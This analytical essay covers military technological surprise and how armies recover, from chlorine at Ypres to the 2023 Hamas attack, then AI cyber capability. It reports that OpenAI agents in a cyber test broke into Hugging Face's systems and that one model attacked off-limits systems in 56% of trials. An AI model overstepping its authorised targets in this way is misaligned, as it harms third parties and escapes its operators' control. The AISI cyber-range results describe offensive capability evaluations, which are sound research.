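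Almost nothing in the device was new. Ukraine managed to get short-range drones within range of aircraft that Russia had parked in the open because it relied on distance to protect them. Russia had some warning here too. In August 2023 a small drone destroyed a bomber at the Soltsy air base, and British military intelligence said at the time that the drone had probably taken off from inside Russia. The larger operation took 18 months to prepare, so Ukraine was probably working on it within a few months of the Soltsy attack.

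### One strategic surprise or many tactical ones

Accumulated casualties from roadside bombs did more to undermine American assumptions about the war than any single bomb. No bomb overturned an assumption by itself, though the one at Haditha came close for those who trusted in heavier armour. In 2004 General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, said that insurgents meant to use the bombs, and pictures of their effects, to force the United States to leave. A year later General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces across the region, warned that the casualties might wear down the American public.

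Yet in 2007, when attacks were at their height, the United States sent more troops. Langan Riekhof and Lin think IEDs temporarily shifted the balance of power on the ground and extended American involvement, arguably by years, which was not what the bombers wanted. The lasting effect came afterwards, when, as Shell observes, the United States turned to air strikes, raids and local partners and kept its own troops away from areas full of bombs, although IEDs were not the only reason. On this evidence, the bombs amounted to a strategic surprise through repeated use, because they made it too difficult to hold territory in the way American leaders had planned.

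Spider's Web was closer to a single strategic surprise. It struck bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and disproved the assumption that distance protected them. But the balance of power barely changed, because Russia has most of its nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, and its remaining bombers kept launching cruise missiles at Ukraine.

Tracy argues in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* that new weapons, such as Russia's glide bombs and hypersonic missiles, usually come to seem ordinary once armies have used them, whether they first looked revolutionary or crude. Small drones fit this pattern, since soldiers now treat them as standard equipment. This doesn't necessarily mean that analysts exaggerated their importance at first, because a weapon can also seem ordinary when everyone has reorganised around it. The armies of the First World War took several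 years to learn how to attack against machine guns, as Tracy also notes, and by then the guns no longer seemed strange.

### Low cost, open parts and many makers

When a bomb costs $265 or a drone costs $500, people with little training can learn what works through repeated failure. Because bomb parts also have civilian uses, attempts to restrict them in Afghanistan caused a fertiliser shortage for farmers, and IEDs still became cheaper over the course of the wars. A shipment of telephones or racing-drone motors also gives intelligence services no warning sign comparable to a reactor or a missile plant.

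The number of makers matters even more. A Pentagon official told Atkinson that Iraq had at least 160 insurgent cells. Suppose each cell tries one new idea a month and each idea has only a 2% chance of beating the current countermeasure. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^160 ≈ 0.96

A single laboratory testing one idea a month would have the same success in one month out of fifty. The other cells can then copy the successful idea, and the surprised army can't stop the process by spying on one programme or killing one designer. The calculation assumes that the cells worked independently, which they did not, so the true figure would be lower.

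All this made redesign fast. A bomb maker could replace a radio trigger with a wire in an afternoon, while the Marines waited 21 months for the first contract for a better truck. But some surprises depended on states. The penetrators probably required Iranian help, as did many of the Houthis' missiles, and getting 117 drones past the Russian border took a state security service.

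## How armed forces recover from surprise

A surprised force recovers by restoring its ability to fight effectively. American forces in Iraq needed more than four years to get large numbers of mine-resistant trucks, while other armies have found at least a partial answer to a new weapon within days. Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer who led a tank brigade in the 2006 Lebanon war, has tried to explain such differences. In *On Flexibility*, he argues that battlefield surprise is inevitable, so armed forces should rely less on predicting it and more on their ability to adapt.

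### Four kinds of flexibility

A surprised army loses time at several points. Soldiers have to notice that their usual methods have stopped working, and someone has to find a better method. Commanders then have to approve it, and other units have to learn about it and receive any equipment it requires. Each of Finkel's four kinds of flexibility shortens part of this delay.

An army can more easily admit that a method has failed if its doctrine, its official ideas about how to fight, is flexible. Finkel wants senior officers to encourage their juniors to challenge doctrine, and he wants doctrine to give balanced attention to all forms of war. An army that has studied only attack must invent its defence under fire. Even with balanced doctrine, he expects modern forces to have to invent the last 30% in the field.

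Flexible organisation and equipment help a force improvise. Finkel recommends combining different arms, such as tanks, infantry and artillery, in the same unit, having several ways to do each important job, and using equipment that engineers can modify. If a new weapon defeats the tanks, the infantry beside them may still be able to deal with it.

Flexible command and thinking help armed forces respond to surprise sooner. Commanders who have trained against unexpected problems are less likely to freeze, and junior officers who are allowed to act on their own initiative don't have to wait for permission from headquarters. Finkel thinks this flexibility depends on flexible doctrine, presumably because few officers will experiment in an army that punishes dissent.

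The remaining kind is fast learning in war, in which a solution spreads from the unit that found it to all the others. As with the insurgent cells in Iraq, many separate attempts make an early success likely. If fifty battalions meet a new weapon and each has a 10% chance per day of finding an answer, a battalion working alone needs ten days on average, but at least one battalion will almost certainly succeed on the first day. If the army can pass on that answer within a day, nearly every battalion has it by the end of the second day. Real armies will be slower, because nobody may recognise the answer at first and it may not work everywhere.

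Finkel grades recovery by its result. In the best outcome, the victim recovers fully and also sets the enemy a new problem. The next best is neutralising the damage, followed by reducing it. A force that cannot reduce the damage has failed. He applies this scale to seven campaigns from the Second World War onwards, four of which were successes.

Finkel studied only seven cases and knew how each one ended, so he could easily have judged an army flexible because it recovered. Asher (2015), a retired Israeli intelligence officer, accepts much of the argument in *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, but thinks it should not detract from the effort to know the enemy, which makes surprise less likely.

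### Chlorine at Ypres

The gas attack at Ypres in Belgium is not one of Finkel's seven cases, so it is a small independent test. On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards French and Algerian trenches. Armies had used irritant gases before, but never a lethal one on this scale. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sank into the trenches and damaged men's lungs until they filled with fluid. Early Allied reports put the dead at 5,000. Later estimates range from about 800 to 1,400, with perhaps two or three thousand more injured.

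The survivors fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The Germans advanced about three kilometres and then stopped, partly because their high command had regarded the attack as an experiment and had not provided the reserves to exploit it. A German deserter had warned the French more than a week earlier, describing the cylinders and showing his captors a protective pad, but senior officers did not believe him.

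On 24 April the Germans released chlorine gas against Canadian troops, some of whom held wet cloths over their mouths. Chlorine dissolves in water, so even a handkerchief soaked in urine stopped part of it. In May the British army issued cotton pads soaked in chemicals that neutralise chlorine. By 6 July it had given all its troops in France a flannel hood treated in the same way, with a window to see through. British forces released chlorine at Loos on 25 September, though in places it blew back over their trenches.

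By Finkel's scale, the British response to gas in 1915 was a full recovery with a counterattack, and it took five months. Few historians would call the British army of 1915 a model of flexible doctrine, but the chemistry was well understood, the hoods were cheap to make, and the front hardly moved while factories made them. Germany then turned to phosgene in December 1915 and, in 1917, to mustard gas, which also burns skin that a mask does not cover.

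### Chaff over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of paper strips coated with aluminium foil. A strip reflects radar best when its length is about half the radar's wavelength. The main German gun-laying and fighter-control radar used a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British cut the strips to about 27 centimetres. A single bundle produced an echo like a bomber's. German controllers, who guided each night fighter to a target from the ground, could no longer tell which echoes were aircraft.

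The British had workable chaff from the spring of 1942 but held it back for more than a year because their own radar was equally vulnerable and the officers defending Britain feared that German bombers would use it in return. They changed their minds when Germany had few bombers left in the west and better British radar was arriving. Germany, as Handel recounted, had stopped its own chaff programme for fear of revealing the idea to the British, who already knew it.

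The British lost 12 of the 791 bombers they sent on the first night, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on Hamburg. In the next three large raids on the city, their losses rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. Storms caused some of the losses in the last raid, but the German defenders had also begun to adapt.

Hajo Herrmann, a German bomber pilot, had already been testing an unorthodox method that did not need radar. Single-seat day fighters flew above the target and looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights. The German air force expanded the method within three days of the first chaff attack. This is good evidence for Finkel's argument, since an outsider had been allowed to experiment before anyone needed the result.

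Asher writes that German engineers also gave night fighters upward-firing guns to attack bombers from below, where they were vulnerable. He also describes a German receiver, unaffected by chaff, that homed in on transmitters in the Pathfinders, the aircraft that marked targets for the other bombers. By early 1944 many night fighters also carried a radar with a wavelength of several metres, which the short chaff strips hardly disturbed. On 30 March 1944 the British lost 95 of the 795 bombers they sent to Nuremberg, though a bright moon and a predictable route helped the defenders.

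This answer worked for only a few months. In July 1944 a German crew landed in England by mistake, and the British captured the new radar and started dropping longer strips.

### The Soviet T-34

German troops took the Soviet Union by surprise on 22 June 1941, but within days they met a tank they had not expected, the Soviet T-34. It had a powerful gun, wide tracks that coped with mud, and sloping armour. A plate 45 millimetres thick, leaning back 60 degrees from the vertical, presents 90 millimetres of steel to a shell arriving horizontally. The standard German anti-tank gun could rarely penetrate the tank from the front.

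The Germans had missed a hint that spring. Soviet officers visiting German tank factories refused to believe that the Panzer IV was Germany's heaviest tank, which suggested that the Soviets had a heavier one.

German crews improvised, firing at T-34s with field artillery and with 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns, which they had used against heavily armoured tanks in France the year before. This flexibility in equipment gave them a partial answer within days, but their tanks and other guns had to get close to the T-34 or hit it from the side.

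There seems to be no reliable count of the German tanks destroyed by T-34s. The Soviet Union lost about 2,300 T-34s in 1941, many to breakdowns or lack of fuel, because their crews had little training and their units had few radios. The T-34 was an excellent tank, but it did little to stop the German advance that summer. It made its strongest impression in October, when T-34s ambushed a German tank division near Mtsensk, south of Moscow, and German commanders demanded a better tank of their own.

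Germany developed its lasting answer to the T-34 in stages. Designers fitted the Panzer III with a better gun, and by the summer offensive of 1942 some Panzer IVs had a long 75-millimetre gun that could destroy a T-34 at ordinary fighting ranges. The Panther, a new tank with sloping armour, first fought in July 1943. Most of the roughly 200 sent into battle were out of action within a week, many because they had broken down.

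Asher says that these measures minimised the damage, which is the lowest level of recovery that Finkel counts as a success. Even that may overstate the long-term result, because German engineers worked out how to destroy T-34s but the army could not destroy enough of them. Germany built about 6,000 Panthers, while Soviet factories had built more than 50,000 T-34s by the end of the war.

### Anti-tank missiles in 1973

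When Egypt crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973, its infantry carried large numbers of the Soviet Sagger missile, which could hit a tank three kilometres away. An operator steered the missile with a joystick, sending signals down a thin wire that unrolled behind it. Soldiers with rocket-propelled grenades attacked tanks that were too close for the missile to hit. Israeli intelligence had known about the Sagger, but few tank crews had trained against it, and nobody had expected so many.

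The Israeli army had concluded from its victory in 1967 that tanks could attack with little help from infantry or artillery. About two-thirds of the roughly 290 tanks defending the canal were out of action within a day. Egyptian tanks and short-range rockets probably hit more of them than missiles did. A larger Israeli counterattack failed on 8 October.

Israeli tank crews worked out a drill against the Sagger missile within days. The missile took about 25 seconds to fly three kilometres, and its operator had to steer it until impact, so a crew that saw the launch had time to warn others, swerve and fire at the operator. Units also began to move infantry and mortars forward with the tanks. According to *On Flexibility*, Israeli commanders adapted quickly because the army was informal and accustomed to improvising, even though it lacked a good mix of weapons.

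When Egyptian tanks attacked into open ground on 14 October, the Israelis were ready and destroyed more than 200 of them. The Israelis crossed the canal the following night. The missile drill only partly explains this success, because the Egyptians had also left their prepared positions. Better equipment took longer to arrive. Israel first used explosive armour, which disrupts the warhead of an incoming missile, in Lebanon in 1982.

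Israeli pilots went through a similar process with anti-aircraft missiles. Asher reports that they reduced the heat their aircraft gave off and that, by the end of the war, the air force and Israeli industry had worked out how the SAM-6, an important missile, was guided. In June 1982, Israel destroyed 17 of 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon in one day.

| Surprise | Date | First improvised answer | Lasting answer | Time to lasting answer |
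|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at Ypres | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloths, after 2 days | Treated hoods, July 1915 | 11 weeks |
| T-34 tank | June 1941 | Artillery and anti-aircraft guns, within days | Long 75 mm tank gun, summer 1942 | About 1 year |
| Chaff | 24 July 1943 | Day fighters used at night, after 3 days | Longer-wave radar, early 1944 | About 6 months |
| Sagger missile | 6 October 1973 | Evasion drill, within days | Explosive armour, in use by June 1982 | Almost 9 years |

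In all four cases, soldiers found a first answer within days, using things they already had. Lasting answers depended much more on factories, and when they arrived depends on what one counts as a lasting answer. For example, if the lasting answer to the Sagger was to move infantry with the tanks, Israel had begun to adopt it within weeks.

### France in 1940

Finkel counts France's defeat in 1940 as the clearest failure to recover from surprise. Germany attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best French and British troops in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

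The French army had little of the flexibility he recommends. Its doctrine called for carefully prepared battles under close central control, with artillery setting the pace. The supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters and relied heavily on telephones and messengers, so his orders were often out of date. He had also sent his main mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, and when Winston Churchill asked him on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, he said there was none.

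But the French did learn. Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin, ordered his troops to turn villages and woods into strongpoints and to keep fighting even after tanks had passed them. When the Germans attacked this line on 5 June, the defenders destroyed many tanks and held for a few days. The French had found a workable answer in less than four weeks, slower than the Israelis in 1973 but faster than the Germans against the T-34. By then, though, France had lost too many troops to hold the line.

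Gray offers a simpler explanation of the difference. He thinks water saved Britain in 1940 and distance saved the Soviet Union in 1941, while France had neither. The Germans needed to advance only about 250 kilometres from Sedan to reach the Channel, but Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the Soviet border. The Soviet army began the war with a command system at least as rigid as the French one and lost far more men in its first months, yet it survived. In Finkel's own cases, Britain was slow to recover against German armour and the Soviet Union was slow to recover in Afghanistan, but neither was occupied as a result.

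France therefore differs from the other cases in that its command was slow and the enemy could win before the French caught up. Flexibility matters most to a country with little room to retreat, because it can lose the war before a slow recovery is complete.

### The effects of surprise

Gray argues that achieving surprise does not ensure the consequences the attacker wants, and that it has rarely brought decisive victory. He writes that the victim largely controls the effects of a surprise, even though the enemy controls whether it happens. An attacker who relies on surprise to make up for weakness may have no second plan if the victim survives. Gray makes an exception for a large nuclear attack.

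The Germans at Ypres surprised their enemy completely but had too few reserves to use the gap they opened. Armies of that period also lacked the vehicles and reliable radios to exploit such a gap quickly. By contrast, the American bombing at the start of the 2003 Iraq war surprised nobody. Some officials hoped the shock would make Iraq unwilling or unable to resist, but Gray says it failed to do so.

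He overstates how much control the victim has, though. Once the Germans had crossed the Meuse, France could do little to slow their advance to the Channel, and flexibility would not have restored the armies it lost there. The victim's control depends partly on how much damage the attacker does before the victim first responds.

Surprise seems to increase the damage an attack does. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) compiled more than 100 cases of military surprise and deception between 1914 and 1968, and found that forces that achieved surprise inflicted many more casualties for each one they suffered than forces that did not.

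Whaley's method makes the size of this effect hard to trust. He treated a large difference between the two sides' casualties as a clue that surprise or deception had occurred, and then looked for other evidence of it. That could create a link between surprise and casualties even where none exists. Suppose surprise had no effect in 100 battles, and one side lost five times as many men as the other in 20 of them, while losses were equal in the remaining 80. A researcher who searches harder in the lopsided battles might detect surprise in 15 of those 20, but in only 20 of the other 80. The average ratio would then be:

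- with surprise detected: (15 × 5 + 20 × 1) / 35 ≈ 2.7
- without: (5 × 5 + 60 × 1) / 65 ≈ 1.3

Surprise would appear to double the ratio even though it had no effect. But Whaley required independent evidence for each case, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example.

Whaley's cases are also not a random sample of battles. They include famous operations such as Pearl Harbor and the Normandy landings, which historians have studied closely for signs of deception. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of operations, against earlier estimates of more than 80%. That result measures how common deception is, not how surprise affects casualties, but it suggests that well-known cases give a distorted picture. Whaley's list also includes Hiroshima, where the attacker lost nobody, and a few such extremes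 can dominate an average.

The Dupuy Institute provides some separate support for Whaley's finding. Trevor Dupuy, an American analyst who built mathematical models of combat, observed that surprise reduces the casualties of the side that achieves it, increases the other side's, and lets the attacker advance faster. The direction of Whaley's finding is therefore believable even if its size is not. However, Dupuy was studying tactical surprise, and a side can inflict far more casualties than it suffers in one battle and still lose the war, as Japan did after Pearl Harbor.

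### Recovering from surprise by AI

Finkel believes that flexibility is as relevant to AI as to earlier technology, because most of AI's tactical uses, such as drone swarms and self-guiding vehicles, can produce the same kinds of surprise. As a model, he offers reforms that the Israeli army introduced between 2014 and 2019, when he led the Dado Center, an Israeli military institute that helps commanders develop new ways of fighting. However, the army designed those reforms for enemies such as Hezbollah and Hamas and gave little thought to these enemies' use of AI.

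Commanders at the Dado Center looked for gaps in their own ideas before studying the enemy. In brigade exercises, the mission could change at the start, and failure was part of the training. From 2014 the chief of staff took part in a yearly exercise, which Finkel called a mental vaccination, that confronted him with strategic surprises like the one in 1973. The army used a computer test to assess officer cadets' ability to notice changes in an enemy's behaviour, and gave extra training to those who struggled.

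The army also built a system for learning during war. Officers in brigades and divisions collect reports of new enemy weapons and tactics. A central team works out responses and aims to send them to all units within 24 hours. Finkel admits that commanders' training in using the system has been uneven.

He suggests adding AI-based surprises to exercises and finding cheap ways to mislead an enemy's AI, much as inexpensive jammers can disrupt satellite navigation. He thinks one quick but wrong decision might even persuade an enemy to stop relying on AI for advice. The history of chaff gives some reason to doubt this, since the Germans responded to it by building better radar. He also favours starting a large campaign with a limited operation to learn what the enemy can do before committing the main force. The Israeli army did not immediately adopt that proposal.

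A 24-hour cycle suits lessons that fit in a message, such as a way to hide vehicles from a particular image recogniser. It would help much less if the enemy's advantage came from a generally better model or far more computing power, a problem more like the T-34 than the Sagger. The lesson may also be wrong by the time it arrives if the enemy can update its recogniser overnight. And troops can report only what they notice, so the learning centre could receive no reports of an AI system that quietly feeds them false information.

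### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel after nearly a decade of these reforms. Wirtz describes a combined assault with rockets, drones, powered paragliders, boats, bulldozers and about 4,000 raiders. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Every tool was familiar, so this was mainly a doctrinal surprise, the kind Finkel's theory covers.

The units on the border were at half strength because of a holiday, and the first Israeli response was piecemeal. Wirtz reports that the army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack, because it considered one impossible. In this, the army fell seriously short of the attitude the reforms were meant to produce. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst had warned that Hamas was training for at least part of the plan that Israel had obtained, but officers dismissed the warning. Finkel's flexible doctrine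 requires officers to take such challenges from subordinates seriously, and yearly exercises in strategic surprise had apparently not taught enough of them to do so.

Flexible command worked better in places. Soldiers, police officers and even retired generals drove south without waiting for orders and fought with whatever weapons they could find. But they often did not know where the attackers were or which other Israelis were nearby. Drones had knocked out cameras and communications along the fence, and raiders had broken into the headquarters of the division responsible for Gaza. In an inquiry published in February 2025, the army acknowledged that the division had been overrun for hours.

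The learning system had little chance to help. Hamas did most of its killing on the first day, before a 24-hour cycle could finish, and a headquarters fighting for its survival cannot collect lessons. Israel regained control of its territory within days and began a large ground invasion of Gaza on 27 October. Wirtz sees this as what usually happens once surprise fades and the stronger side can use its strength. On Finkel's scale, Israel's response might even count as a successful recovery.

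That grade would leave out what Israel lost on the first day. Finkel's theory concerns armies that can give up some ground and equipment to gain time, but the people living beside the Gaza fence could not wait for the army to recover. For them, Asher's point about knowing the enemy and having enough alert troops near the border to withstand a mistake about the enemy's intentions both matter more than a faster recovery. Israel could have kept those troops there without predicting the date or method of the attack.

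## Sudden AI gains that could shift the balance of power

Israel could withstand the Hamas attack of October 2023 because it was far stronger than Hamas. A state surprised by an equal might not have time to recover, and several writers fear that AI could suddenly give one great power the chance to defeat another this way. AI might break into the computer networks a rival depends on, speed up weapons research so much that the rival can't respond, or find the missiles and submarines the rival hides so that it can always strike back. Each outcome would take several steps, and the evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the early ones.

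### Tests of AI cyberattack

For a cyberattack to shift the balance between great powers, the AI system would have to find flaws in the enemy's software, use them to break into many important networks, and stay there unnoticed until ordered to act. It would then have to disable something that matters in war, such as communications or fuel supplies, long enough for the attacker's armed forces to benefit.

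The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured parts of this chain on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

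Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

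| Model (2026) | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to detect small differences between models. A model that finishes one run in five on average would finish three or more out of ten about 32% of the time, and one or none about 38% of the time. The average number of steps is a better guide, and Mythos Preview is well ahead of Kimi K3 on that measure.

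The network was also an easy target because its builders had deliberately included a route through it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI estimates the pace of progress using a separate set of shorter exercises, each rated by how long it would take a human expert. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could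 not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

The exercises are now too easy to settle the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, none takes longer than twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the earlier estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A separate Lyptus Research study, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The speed of progress on such exercises is therefore fairly well established, but neither study measures progress against a defended network.

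### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a tougher simulation, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. It has stronger protection and no planted route to the target. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

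The result surprised the people who built the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it". It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168, so five hours may have been the fastest run. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra thus cost less than the $265 roadside bomb in Shell's comparison, excluding the enormous cost of developing the model.

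Several conditions still favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, automatic protection was running but no security team was watching, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have helped them.

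In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

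### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra the first model to receive Critical, its highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

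The company's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models can exploit known software flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer flaws, and it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with OpenAI's own or outside experts, Astra also used previously unreported flaws to break through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

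*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tested the model with OpenAI, gives a less favorable picture. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none in the most difficult group, and Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's threshold requires success against many protected systems, not all. The rating supports the claim that Astra can find serious unknown flaws, but is weak evidence that the model could defeat the best-protected military networks.

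### From a break-in to a military advantage

Staying hidden looks like one of the hardest steps. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in most of Irregular's tests, but the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, says in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that future tests should include active defenders.

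Time makes hiding harder. Suppose a plan needs access to ten enemy networks, and the attacker has a 5% chance each month of losing any one of them. After six months, the chance that all ten still work is:

0.95^(10 × 6) ≈ 0.05

On average, the attacker would still have about seven of the ten. A planner would therefore want many more ways in than the attack required. AI could help by making them easier to find, though each extra intrusion also gives the defender another chance to detect the attacker.

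Even a successful cyberattack has to produce a lasting advantage. Stuxnet disabled about a fifth of the centrifuges at Natanz but delayed Iran by only about six months. A few hours without radar while aircraft are already on their way could matter more than a week without electricity when no army is ready to exploit it. None of the 2026 tests measures whether an attack would produce a military advantage. The argument for a decisive cyberattack is weakest where it assumes that breaking into networks would disable armed forces in time to change a war.

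Danzig claims that the first mover gains a large but temporary advantage in defence as well as attack. He told ChinaTalk that this holds whether AI favours attack or defence in the long run, and that exploits planted in a rival's software could deter an attack.

Defenders are already getting some of this benefit. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow, and reported the flaws it found to the software's maintainers. A defender can also run an AI attack on its own network every night and fix the flaws it finds.

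But armed forces can't always fix the flaws they find. Some of their equipment runs on old software, and a ship at sea or a missile on alert can't easily stop for an update. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and disconnect systems they can't update, but a commander may have no replacement for such a system. Backup radios and practice in working without a network are probably as valuable to armed forces as better patching. RAND also saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress another had left behind on a target, so an incomplete cleanup may make the next attack easier.

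An attacker also needs its AI agents to obey orders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later gave models similar hard tasks to see whether they would attack off-limits systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. That difference would matter greatly to a state preparing a secret attack, because an agent that went beyond its target could expose the plan.

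### Superweapons and wonder weapons

A state could also use AI to design weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advanced AI could lead to a "superweapon" and take rivals by surprise. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost every intellectual task.

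They describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, but those rivals could still deter it with nuclear weapons. Their examples include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new electromagnetic weapons and better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent too, for instance through a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a rival that learned to counter one weapon might then face a new one.

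In his 2025 Senate testimony, RAND's Mitre listed "wonder weapons" among the problems that human-level AI might create. His main example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace. He treated such weapons as a possibility that governments should prepare for, but did not claim that any particular one was coming.

The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent, but physicists in 1939 could already name the material it would need and describe the reaction, whereas nobody can say which principle an AI superweapon would use. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some possibilities cannot be foreseen today, which is fair but makes the claim hard to test.

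*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology. Cortés reached the mainland in 1519 and needed more than two years to take the Aztec capital. He had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. His weapons helped, but without the allies he would probably have lost.

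### Experiments, factories and training

The argument for superweapons is strongest if research is what holds weapons back. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, with four for research and design (R) and two each for physical testing (E), manufacture (M), and training and deployment (D). If AI makes research k times faster, the total time is:

T = R/k + E + M + D

With research ten times faster, the programme takes 6.4 years instead of ten, and even with instant research it takes six. To get the weapon much sooner, the state must also speed up the physical work. If research is ten times faster and the other three stages take half as long, the total falls to 3.4 years.

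Stealth aircraft show how long these stages can take. The central idea behind the F-117 passed an important test when a small prototype flew in December 1977, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until October 1983. The MRAP needed no new science, and factories were already building it when Gates made it a priority, but it still took another year and a half to reach the war zones in large numbers.

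AI can shorten some physical stages. Engineers can replace some tests with simulations and use AI to plan a factory or train a crew. But a simulation of something truly new may be wrong, so someone has to check it against a real test, and soldiers need time to learn what a weapon does badly.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up military research. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case for a substantial acceleration of science was getting stronger, but that very few measurements existed and nobody had a sound way to project them. They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, though this is a goal more than evidence of speed. They contrast this with the worry of the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that accurate AI predictions could keep researchers attached to wrong theories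 for longer.

The best recent evidence of AI doing original research comes from Zero Energy. AISI says the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and that it had seen none of this in its earlier simulations. They did this in hours. But a computer can run an experiment on software almost at once, and little is lost if it fails. Testing a new submarine detector takes longer, because someone has to build it, take it to sea and find a submarine.

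A sudden gain is most plausible where the new weapon is mainly software and the equipment it runs on is already in service. An army with 100,000 drones could give them all better target recognition in a single update, without building a new factory. The update would still need testing, but this could take weeks instead of years. Rivals would have much more time to respond to a new kind of missile or aircraft.

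Faster research could still make surprise more likely by removing early warning signs. Pruet and colleagues point out that work inside a data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside. Spies would then get their first clue from a prototype or a factory order, although that could still come years before the weapon was available in large numbers.

A rival can respond by doing similar research. British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and kept their work private, but academics published the same idea some years later. Pruet and colleagues say that a good enough AI could in principle rediscover such technical secrets without theft. Handel advised states to assume that the enemy knows as much as they do, and a state could follow this advice by using AI to search for ways to defeat its own weapons.

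### Finding hidden nuclear forces

The most dangerous use of AI might be to help a state find its rival's nuclear forces. Some countries carry missiles on trucks or in submarines so that no attacker can be sure of destroying them all in a disarming first strike, before they can be fired. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate every mobile launcher or make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide.

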